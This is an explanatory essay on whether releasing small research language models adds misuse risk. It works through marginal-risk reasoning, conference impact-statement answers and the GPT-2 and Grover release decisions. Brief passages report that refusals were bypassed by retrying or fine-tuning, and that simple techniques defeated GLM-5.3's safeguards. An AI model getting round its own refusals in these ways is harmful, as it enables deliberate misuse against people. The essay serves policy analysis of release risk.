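# Does releasing a small research language model add misuse risk when stronger models are already public?

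## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is, picks one and adds it to the passage. By repeating this step, it can produce an email, a news story or working software. The predictions depend on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that start out random. During training, a developer runs the program over a large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model.

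The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, keeps the weights private and runs the model on computers it controls, and people send the model requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2 and SmolLM from Hugging Face. Many small research models are released in one of these open forms. Their developers train them to test a method or an idea, and other researchers need the weights to check the work or build on it. These models are far less capable than the best public models.

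Releasing a small research language model makes it available to people who want to misuse it, meaning to do deliberate harm with it, such as by producing propaganda, scams or abuse. Researchers often argue, in a sentence or two near the end of a paper, that this adds little risk because people with bad intentions can already use stronger models. That may well be true, but the argument combines several claims, some about models and some about people, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

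### Why nobody can take a release back

Once many people hold the weights, the developer has almost no way to recover them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) review the developer's remaining options in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer can ask the sites that host the file to remove it, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can share them. Users can easily ignore licence terms that forbid harmful uses, and those terms are hard to enforce. Limits on who may download a model have worked no better. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, in 2023, for approved researchers, but the weights soon circulated publicly.

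The maker also loses most of its safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. Monitoring, filters and bans on individual users require control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. A developer therefore cannot apply them to copies on other people's machines. A developer can also train a model to decline harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in the weights when they are released. But anyone who has the weights can often remove it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning is not always needed. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

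How much this matters depends on what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button", but also that even the ten most downloaded ones differ too widely in ability and risk for one label to cover them. Permanently releasing a harmless model does no harm, but permanence makes it more serious to guess wrong about whether a model is harmless.

Misuse of small models is also harder to monitor, because they can run on private machines, while the largest open-weight models mostly need data-centre hardware. A company that hosts models for customers knows which ones they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such hosts to watch for misuse. A model on a private machine has no such host. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 26 billion weights and runs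 on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*.

### The premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The new model can do nothing harmful that existing models cannot do.
2. The people who might misuse it can get those existing models just as easily.
3. They know of the existing models and would use them.
4. So releasing the new model adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse.

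The natural way to assess the claim about ability is to compare test scores, but a model with a lower average score can still be the best at a particular task. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 12 points behind the leading model overall. Yet Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the ranking. A small research model is unlikely to beat the leaders at anything so broad. But it might be the best tool available for some narrow kind of harm if its maker has trained it hard on a single skill, such as imitating a certain style of writing or working in a language that larger developers neglect. Its low general score would not be evidence against that.

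"Just as easily" must also cover price, hardware, the need for an account, and the chance of a refusal or a ban. If a closed model reliably refuses to write scam letters, a scammer can't use it for that, however capable it is. Kapoor and colleagues, however, warn against assuming that a closed release is safe just because it is closed. Prices can also differ greatly. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

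The argument works only if at least one existing model is both stronger than the small research model and easy to get, for the misuse in question. The strongest models are closed, and the companies that run them monitor their use. The models that anyone can download and alter are somewhat weaker. A researcher who cites Claude to show that stronger models exist, and a downloadable model to show that models are easy to get, has not yet shown that any single model is both.

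The claim that people know of the existing models and would use them is about behaviour, so test scores cannot confirm or refute it. Someone who could download a stronger model may never do so because they have not heard of it or cannot set it up. A new release with a simple installer or a lot of publicity could reach that person first.

### Marginal risk

The quantity in dispute has a name, marginal risk, and a simple definition:

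```
marginal risk = R(with release) − R(without release)
```

R stands for the total risk of misuse. "Marginal" means "additional", as in economics, so a marginal risk can be large. The baseline is the situation without the release. Kapoor and colleagues build a six-step procedure around comparing risk with this baseline. In their example, an open-weight model can supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the public internet, so the model's ability to supply it does not show that the model adds risk.

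Added misuse risk can reasonably be measured against more than one baseline. Comparing release with the world as it stands helps decide whether to release the model at all. Comparing it with offering the same model in a more restricted way, such as through a monitored service, helps decide whether to release the weights. AI companies have also had to decide whether to compare their models with a world without AI or one that already contains their rivals' products.

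Uplift is how much more one person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. An experiment can measure uplift, but marginal risk also depends on how many people are involved and what each of them would have done otherwise.

One way to take that step is to sort the people who would misuse a model by how the release changes their behaviour. Some would have misused no model at all without it. Call their number n_new, and the average harm each does with the new model h_new. Others, n_switch of them, would have done h_old each with an older model and now give it up for the new one. A further group, n_both, keep the older model and add the new one to it, which takes the harm each of them does from h_old to h_both. People who ignore the release do the same harm either way, so they cancel out in the subtraction. What remains is:

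```
marginal risk = n_new·h_new + n_switch·(h_new − h_old) + n_both·(h_both − h_old)
```

If everyone who might misuse the new model would otherwise have misused an existing one, n_new is zero. If the new model also does no more harm than the old one when people switch to it, the switching term is zero or negative. Neither premise determines h_both, because two models together may do something that neither can do alone.

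Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Let n_both be zero for the moment. Five people start misusing a model because of the release, and twenty switch to it from an older one. The new model is the weaker of the two, so that h_new is 2 and h_old is 3:

```
5·2 + 20·(2 − 3) = 10 − 20 = −10
```

Total harm goes down. Now suppose that the older model is a closed one, and that its maker monitors users well enough to cut the harm each of them manages to do from 3 to 1:

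```
5·2 + 20·(2 − 1) = 10 + 20 = +30
```

Each model's ability is the same in both cases, and the new model is still the weaker one. The release has become harmful because twenty people have moved from a model whose maker monitored them to one that nobody monitors. So whether the release raises or lowers total harm depends on who switches and from which model, as well as on ability. With these numbers, the release lowers total harm if h_old is above 2.5 and raises it if h_old is below 2.5.

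The −10 is somewhat doubtful because it requires twenty people with bad intentions to give up a more harmful tool for a less harmful one, and people generally switch to tools that serve them better. Some might switch anyway because the new model is free or private, and the tool that suits a scammer is not always the one that does the most damage. Still, a figure near zero is a more realistic best case.

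People who combine models can still cancel the gain. Suppose ten people use a strong closed model for research and planning, where each request looks harmless, and a small downloaded model for the passages the closed model will not write. If combining the two raises the harm each person does from 3 to 4, the last term is +10, which cancels the −10.

The formula treats harms as if they simply add and leaves out defenders, who may adapt. It also covers only one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, so a hundred releases could each pass the test against the one before and together still leave the world noticeably worse off.

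### The baseline in December 2026

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are closed. In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on a general ranking, the Intelligence Index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 61 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time, based on when a public closed model first reached the same score on a related index. On December 3 the gap was 93 days for Kimi and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other measures give a wider gap. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the Intelligence Index to rely mostly on tests with private questions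 or answers, and the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts October's leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models in hacking ability. Developers may have better models in private, as Raschka notes, but those do not belong in the baseline because people cannot misuse a model they cannot reach.

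A gap of three to seven months at the top hardly matters to the argument about small research models, because far stronger models are already free to download, and at least one of these does little to resist misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. An open-weight model is also a lasting baseline. The maker of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it next year, and a researcher who had relied on it for comparison could not then withdraw their own released model.

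Kimi and GLM-5.3 are too big for an ordinary laptop, however, and the models that do fit are much weaker. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has 15 billion weights and uses fewer than 3 billion of them for each fragment of text. It scored 11 on the Intelligence Index, against Kimi's 46 in October, and in December Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models that use fewer than 4 billion weights at a time. A researcher whose model is worse than MiniCPM5 at the misuse in question can make the argument without mentioning Claude or GPT. If the model is better than any other of its size, the researcher has to show instead that the people who might misuse it on a laptop could just as easily rent time on a larger model.

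## Impact statements in papers on small language models

Researchers usually make this argument in an impact statement, a passage on how their work might affect society, which several conferences require. A typical example is in *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, May 2026), which describes a new kind of diffusion language model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one fragment of text after another. A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once, over many steps. This one gives each fragment its own point on a sphere with many dimensions, and gradually rotates random points towards the points of real fragments.

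Deschenaux and Gulcehre trained separate models on Sudoku puzzles, on TinyGSM (nearly 12 million synthetic maths problems with short Python programs as solutions) and on OpenWebText, an open copy of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The models are tiny by current standards, with 170 million weights. MiniCPM5, which fits on a laptop, has 15 billion, about 90 times as many.

The TinyGSM model solved 12 to 18 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, depending on how it chose each step. The test ran one program per problem and checked the answer. Two established diffusion models, MDLM and Duo, scored 17 to 18 percent at normal settings. At a low temperature, which makes a model keep to its most likely choices, they reached 33 and 36 percent, while the new model stayed at about 18. An autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same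 problems, solved 54 to 63 percent.

In their five-sentence impact statement, Deschenaux and Gulcehre acknowledge that their work carries "the standard risk of misuse to generate misinformation or harmful content". They list the training data and say that the models remain far below the best autoregressive ones. They then argue, "Anyone seeking to cause harm has stronger publicly available models at their disposal." They end by describing their contribution as methodological.

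### Matching the statement to the premises

The clause about being far below the best models supports the premise that the new model can do nothing harmful that existing models cannot. The paper has good evidence of a gap in ability, but that evidence is about maths, and the paper doesn't explain why it would also apply to writing misinformation. Only the OpenWebText model writes prose. For that model, the researchers measured how predictable its text is to a larger language model and how varied its words are, then compared the scores with those of other diffusion models. Neither measure shows whether a reader would believe the text. The premise is still very probably true, since a model that trails an ordinary one of its own size is unlikely to beat one a hundred times larger at writing fake news.

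"Publicly available" is meant to cover the premise about access, but it could describe either a model that anyone can download, which would satisfy the premise, or a chatbot that anyone can open an account with, which might not. The authors don't name a model, so it is unclear which they mean.

The impact statements don't address whether people with bad intentions know of the stronger models and would use them. In Deschenaux and Gulcehre's case, the answer is easy to infer. They published their code, but one training run on TinyGSM costs more than $300, and anyone who can set up that run can also download a better model with much less trouble.

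The argument that stronger models are already public doesn't cover the published method, which other people can apply to larger models. Because diffusion models work on many fragments of text at once, a mature version might produce text faster than autoregressive models do. Deschenaux and Gulcehre suggest that their approach may be easier to scale than earlier ones of its type, though they call this speculation. The risk from the method looks remote because autoregressive models are so far ahead.

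### What the conferences ask for

Impact statements spread through machine learning in 2020, when NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the field's largest conferences, required every author to discuss the work's "potential broader impact", both positive and negative. Reviewers could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, according to the criteria quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said the norms for these statements were "not yet well established" and would take shape over several years.

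*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* notes that authors writing the impact statements NeurIPS required in 2020 had two sentences of official guidance and little else. The study uses thematic analysis, grouping the ideas that recur in a sample of those statements, and suggests how NeurIPS could better fit the requirement to its possible goals. This method works well for learning the range of things authors write, but it cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a release. The sample also predates the period when authors of small-model papers could routinely point to much stronger public models.

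NeurIPS moved to a checklist the following year, explaining in its ethics guidelines that the organisers wanted to consolidate the effort begun in 2020 (NeurIPS, 2021). One of the first questions in NeurIPS's *Checklist* was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version.

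By 2024 the NeurIPS form also had a question on whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". The first example is pretrained language models, with no mention of size. The NeurIPS code of ethics also calls for researchers to put controls on the use of any high-risk models they release, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

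Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Under the guidelines, "N/A" on the safeguards question means that the paper poses no such risks. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist before it reaches reviewers, but under the 2024 instructions a "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. If a reviewer flags a paper for possible misuse, an ethics reviewer examines the claim. NeurIPS tells ethics reviewers that they may well find no problem.

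Under the guidelines, someone who improves a generative model may also reasonably mention that it could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but someone who invents a generic way to train neural networks need not mention that it could help people build deepfake generators faster. A new text-generation method tested on a tiny model falls somewhere between these two cases.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks for less. Its 2024 paper template required an impact statement, but for ordinary work authors could comply fully by pasting in a stock sentence saying that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences needs highlighting.

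### Four answers to the safeguards question

MDLM, one of the two established models in the maths comparison, comes from *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024). Sahoo and colleagues answered "Yes" when asked whether their paper describes safeguards, on the grounds that the models learned from "trivial datasets" and were unlikely to cause harm compared with the best language models. Their reason may be right, but it does not describe a safeguard. "Trivial" also does not seem an apt description of a collection that includes OpenWebText.

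Two years later, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) answered "N/A" to the same question in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*. They wrote that their model needs no further safeguards because it adds no capabilities or risks "beyond those of existing open small-scale language models". The reasoning is nearly the same as in the MDLM paper, and Subham Sekhar Sahoo co-wrote both papers.

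Neither "Yes" nor "N/A" fits the reasoning, since "Yes" should mean that safeguards exist and "N/A" that the model poses no such risk. An author can consistently believe that a model could write propaganda and that releasing it would make no difference, because better propaganda tools are free. The form has no exact option for this belief, and the closest is "No", with the comparison as the reason for having no safeguards. But under the 2024 instructions, "Yes" is generally preferable to "No". A count of papers with safeguards based on these answers would therefore include MDLM.

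The papers also use different baselines. Sahoo and colleagues compare their models with the best language models, which is again a problem because the best models are closed. Yang and colleagues compare theirs with other small open models, which people can download just as easily. This baseline is better but harder to meet, because a small model must be no more useful for harm than similar models, not just less useful than the best ones.

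Yang and colleagues' paper contains the evidence for meeting it, though the checklist answer does not cite that evidence. On OpenWebText, their model reaches a perplexity of at most 22.1, the best for its type. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) An autoregressive model in the same comparison scores 17.5. They also estimate that their method needs about 20 times as much computing as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well.

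Samples of the models' writing are more informative than either number. Yang and colleagues print a generated news story about the American senator Bob Corker. It is laid out like a page from a political news site, including a gap for an advertisement, but it describes the same expert as an analyst at a Virginia brokerage in one paragraph and an economist at MIT a few lines later. The MDLM paper prints an interview about Greek public finances that includes the line "Temporary measures is a real tool for growth, not just for the economy." Incoherent text like this could still do harm by padding out a fake news site that people only skim, but anyone running such a site can get much better text for free.

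Under the separate question on broader impacts, Yang and colleagues answered "Yes" and wrote that harms such as disinformation are "not qualitatively new at this scale". A model could still increase existing harms, for example by letting a spammer produce twice as many messages for the same money. This would matter if their model were cheaper to run than its peers for text of the same quality, but for now the autoregressive models of its size write better.

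Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, use the argument for software built around a language model. They studied LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems designed to have a model build a library of proofs or functions and reuse them on later maths problems, and found that the models hardly ever reused them. LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas (small proven statements), but its published logs show it reusing only one word for word. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues released code and logs, and answered "N/A" because they believe neither system has a higher risk of misuse than the public model inside it.

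Unlike the other baselines, this one guarantees the premise about access, because anyone who runs one of these systems must already have access to the model inside it. The premise about ability may not hold, since a system can do more than its parts. TroVE, for example, has its model write 15 solutions to each problem and keeps the answer that most of them agree on. Elsewhere, the paper mentions two risks of such systems: running code that a model has written, and unexpected behaviour in systems that improve themselves. Both are mainly risks of accidents rather than misuse, so they don't contradict the "N/A", but they show that a short checklist answer can leave out risks its authors recognise.

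Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, answered "Yes" to the NeurIPS question about safeguards without mentioning stronger models. They released 18 models with 130 to 169 million weights, trained on OpenWebText, and saved each at 73 points during training, which makes 1,314 downloadable versions. Their safeguard is documentation that describes acceptable uses. This answers the question, but someone planning a scam can ignore a usage note as easily as a licence. A comparison with stronger public models would have been more convincing, because their own experiments included Pythia models that anybody could already download, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, about 70 times as many as the largest model they released.

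### Safeguards, withholding and measured comparisons

Besides comparing their model with others, some authors cite its own limits. *LittleLearner* (2026) presents a model for studying how the knowledge in training data shapes what a model learns. The researchers filtered the training text to what American children encounter from kindergarten through fifth grade, up to about age eleven. They say the filter and the model's limited scale reduce the risk of misuse compared with general-purpose models. The experiment already needed the filter, so using it as a safeguard required no extra work.

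Filtering the training text should also be harder to undo than trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. Anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on it, and would do better to start with a different model. But filtering only limits what the model knows, so a model with an eleven-year-old's vocabulary can still write a cruel message or a false rumour.

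*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) states that no model with a high risk of misuse has been or will be released, and that the published datasets are too narrow to pose such a risk. This argument does not rely on stronger models being public. Withholding is the only one of these approaches that avoids an irreversible mistake, but it prevents other researchers from examining the withheld models. The paper also files this answer under "N/A", though "Yes" would have been more accurate because deciding what not to publish is a safeguard in the ordinary sense.

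A comparison can also be based on a test of the harm itself. *Apertus* (2025) includes a pre-release risk assessment for a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights, far larger than the others discussed here. One risk was that a user would ask the model to confirm a mistaken and dangerous belief about health. The developers found that the model resisted, though less well in languages with little training text. They decided that this risk should not prevent release because Apertus handled it significantly better than other open-weight models.

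That concerns users' mistakes rather than malice, but the same reasoning would work for misuse. The developers compared Apertus with models people could download instead, on the behaviour they were worried about. This comparison is less useful if Apertus attracts people whose languages other models serve badly. Some of them would otherwise have used no model at all, so doing better than other models overall is little evidence about the risk to them.

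*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) makes the comparison poorly. It answers "NA" on safeguards because its experiments use an open-source reasoning model, "which will pose no such risks". But an open model can be dangerous, as GLM-5.3's skill at hacking shows. Perhaps the answer was meant to say that the paper's version adds no risk beyond that of the original model. That would be a claim about marginal risk, and it would depend on what the further training changed.

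The impact statement in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) attributes most AI risks to the most powerful models and concludes that the work does not meaningfully increase them, "with perhaps the exception of risks associated with capabilities proliferation". That is a large exception, because the research aims to spread abilities to smaller models. The authors hope that wider access will do enough good to offset the risk of bad actors gaining it too. That may be so, but claiming that the benefits offset the harms is different from claiming that the harms are close to zero.

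Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) were in a similar position with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, but they answered "N/A" on both impact and safeguards, on the grounds that the work investigates and improves language models instead of applying them to a social problem. Their software spots a model's typical errors as it writes and makes it try again. With it, a model of 1.5 billion weights wrote TypeScript programs about as well as an unaided one of 8 billion. They released no model, and since the larger model is also free to download, the gain adds little for someone whose computer can run it. It could matter more to someone whose computer can only run the smaller one. One of their four test tasks was designing drug-like molecules, so a sentence on misuse would have been reasonable.

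### Boilerplate or proportion

Many of these answers are arguably boilerplate. They are short and similar, they rarely name a model, and the choice between "Yes" and "N/A" seems almost arbitrary. The conferences have encouraged this by asking for a sentence or two, attaching almost no penalty to a poor answer and, in ICML's case, supplying the wording.

The reply is that a one-line impact statement is enough for a tiny model. A page of analysis would waste authors' and reviewers' time when the model's output can't even keep an expert's job consistent. If every paper included a page, reviewers would also find it harder to notice the few that need attention. NeurIPS accepts in its own guidance that many papers are basic research with no direct path to harm, and that many need no safeguards.

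The reply is right about length, but it matters more whether the line makes a claim that could turn out to be false. "Stronger models are publicly available" is true of every model except the very best, so it applies equally to a Sudoku solver and a 20-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to imitate bank emails. It would still be true if readers found the new model's text more believable than that of any other model its size, a result that ought to worry the authors.

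*LangFlow* (2026) gives a slightly better answer in about the same space. It justifies "N/A" by saying that it studies models with 130 million weights on standard benchmarks and releases no high-risk model. Yang and colleagues tested LangFlow's official weights, so the weights were released, and the answer depends on the model not being high-risk. The only evidence for that is the model's size, but readers can check the number, and 130 million weights is small enough to be fairly strong evidence. For a model with 10 billion weights, the same kind of answer would also need a comparison with models that are already public.

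A handful of papers cannot show how common each kind of answer is, and the NeurIPS checklist has changed since researchers analysed the 2020 statements. Automated checking might improve the answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model vetted papers against the checklist and only the papers' authors saw the results. A similar tool could easily flag a "Yes" that is not supported by any safeguard, or an answer that mentions stronger models without naming one. Authors could ignore it, since reviewers would not see its findings.

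### A statement with its baseline and evidence

Deschenaux and Gulcehre's statement needs few changes to become checkable. With facts from their paper and one named model for comparison, it could read:

> We are publishing code for diffusion language models with 170 million weights. The most likely misuse is producing misleading news text with a model trained on OpenWebText. We compare this risk with what is already possible using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model about nine times larger that anyone can download for free, fine-tune and run on a laptop. Our best model solves 18 percent of GSM8K problems, while an autoregressive model of the same size and training data solves 63 percent. We also expect our models to be worse than Qwen at writing misleading text, but we have not tested this. Anyone able to train a model with our code could run Qwen with less effort, so we expect almost no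 added misuse. This comparison will no longer hold if someone scales our method up to match autoregressive models.

This is about twice as long as the original, but readers can check whether its claims are wrong. Naming Qwen makes clear what "publicly available" means, because the same model is both stronger and free to download. The sentence about effort adds the missing premise about what people would choose. The last sentence covers the method, which lasts longer than any particular set of weights.

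The weakest part of the argument is still the inference from maths scores to misleading text. The new model scores below an ordinary model of its own size on GSM8K, and Qwen is larger and was trained on far more text, so Qwen is very likely better at writing misleading text, but nobody has measured this. It could be tested in an afternoon by giving both models the same fifty headlines and asking colleagues to pick the more believable story for each, without telling them which model wrote which.

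## GPT-2 in 2019: withholding a model that would now count as small

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, no public model wrote as well, so OpenAI could not argue that stronger models were already available. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, a tenth as many as MiniCPM5, which now fits on a laptop. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, but a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI released the smallest version and withheld the largest.

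### Four releases in nine months

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI also held back the training data and code. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

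The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in February 2019 had 124 million weights. (OpenAI first counted 117 million, so older sources give slightly different sizes.) It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. From May, OpenAI called this a staged release, in which it would publish the models from smallest to largest and watch what people did with each before publishing the next. During this period it also shared the larger versions privately with research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

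OpenAI's reasons changed over time. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and added that training a similar system was "well within the reach of many actors already". This is an early, weaker form of the argument that small-model researchers use today. It is weaker because a spammer with no training budget can use a model that anyone can download, but not one that would first have to be trained.

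By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a copy of the full model. It planned to release the full version within a few months unless a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the model in November. It said that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already out, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that publishing the weights would help people detect the model's output. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

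### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested how credible people found GPT-2's news articles. At first, a person generated samples and picked which ones to show readers, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group, 72 percent of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

Some of the credit for that 72 percent belongs to the person who did the picking. The Cornell researchers later used an automated pipeline to produce the articles, and compared three sizes of the model:

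| Weights | Readers who found the articles credible | Average credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

Most readers found the text credible even though nobody had picked the best samples by hand. The table also shows diminishing returns from size, since going from 355 to 774 million weights raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, while doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI cited that smaller gain as a reason to publish the full model.

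This was a calculation of marginal risk that used OpenAI's own August release as the baseline. The full model's gain is 0.84 points when measured against the 355-million-parameter version, which was the largest public GPT-2 until August. Each stage of a staged release raises the baseline for the next, so modest gains can add up here too.

The surveys also measured only whether readers found an article credible, which they can do without changing their opinions. Researchers did not compare models of different sizes on persuasion until later.

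### Extremist text and the limits of detection

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested what a motivated group could do with GPT-2's weights. They fine-tuned the model on four sets of extremist text, one each for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that this misuse was possible but not whether extremists wanted to do it, and a movement with enthusiastic writers may already have enough text.

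Automatic detectors did poorly on the Middlebury samples, although the researchers thought the results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. Text from bigger models was also harder to detect. A simple OpenAI detector based on how often words and word pairs appeared classified 88 percent of texts correctly when the machine-written ones came from the smallest GPT-2, but only 74 percent when they came from the largest. Guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI made a better detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, which reached about 95 percent on text from the largest GPT-2.

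That sounds high, but OpenAI did not think it was enough for a detector working alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a website receives a million articles, that a machine wrote 10,000 of them, and that the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. The share of flagged articles that a machine really wrote is then:

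```
95% accurate:     9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500)  ≈  16%
99.9% accurate:   9,990 / (9,990 + 990)     ≈  91%
```

With the 95 percent detector, five out of six accusations would be false. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

Smaller models tend to produce text that is less convincing and easier to detect, which counts in favour of small research models. But detection accuracy also depended heavily on how words were sampled from the model, and fine-tuning the model made its text harder to detect.

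### Who might have misused it

OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, acting from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was skilled, well-funded groups that plan over long periods, often with government backing.

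OpenAI also monitored online forums. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign of anyone doing it, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had died down by May, and OpenAI thought the news coverage in February had prompted it. If so, some would-be misusers learned about the model because of OpenAI's warning, and a quiet release might have reached fewer of them.

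Monitoring forums is best at detecting the people least able to do damage, since state-backed groups are unlikely to discuss their plans in public. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" was therefore fairly good evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2, but only weak evidence that professionals were not.

Releasing GPT-2's weights probably mattered most to the middle tier, people who could run and fine-tune a downloaded model but would not pay to train one. A government could hire writers or train its own model, and many amateurs would have struggled to run GPT-2 at all.

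### Grover

While OpenAI waited, other researchers built models of the same size. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) presented Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They trained it at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) on 120 gigabytes of news articles, in three sizes that matched GPT-2's at 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights.

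Grover gave its user more control than GPT-2 did. The researchers split each training article into fields for the website, date, authors, headline and body, and trained the model to fill in some fields from the others. A user could therefore supply a false headline and a newspaper's name and get an article in that newspaper's style. Grover could then generate an author's name and a better headline.

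Zellers and colleagues paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each kind, with three raters per article. Articles from known propaganda sites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, while articles Grover generated from the same headlines and other details scored 2.42. For ordinary news, human-written articles still scored higher than Grover's. The workers judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style, so Grover's higher score on propaganda may be mostly due to its similarity in style to the mainstream outlets in its training data.

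The researchers also used Grover as a detector. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the best detectors built from other models distinguished such articles from human-written news with 73 percent accuracy, while a detector built from Grover itself reached 92 percent. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, and that researchers should publish strong ones.

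Rowan Zellers gave further reasons in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Grover's articles were still easy for a machine to detect, and keeping them on message took a lot of human work. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would train something bigger instead of using Grover's weights. The team published the smaller versions openly and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

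The point about cost is persuasive when applied to governments, but to almost nobody else. Few scammers would spend $35,000 on training a model, but many could download one. The team took account of this in its own policy by checking the details of every applicant for the largest version. That precaution would have been pointless if anyone who wanted such a model could make one.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

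Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 on his own. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never used this type of model before. Google gave him free computing time through a programme for researchers, and he worked about 200 hours and spent 600 to 800 euros. On 6 June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

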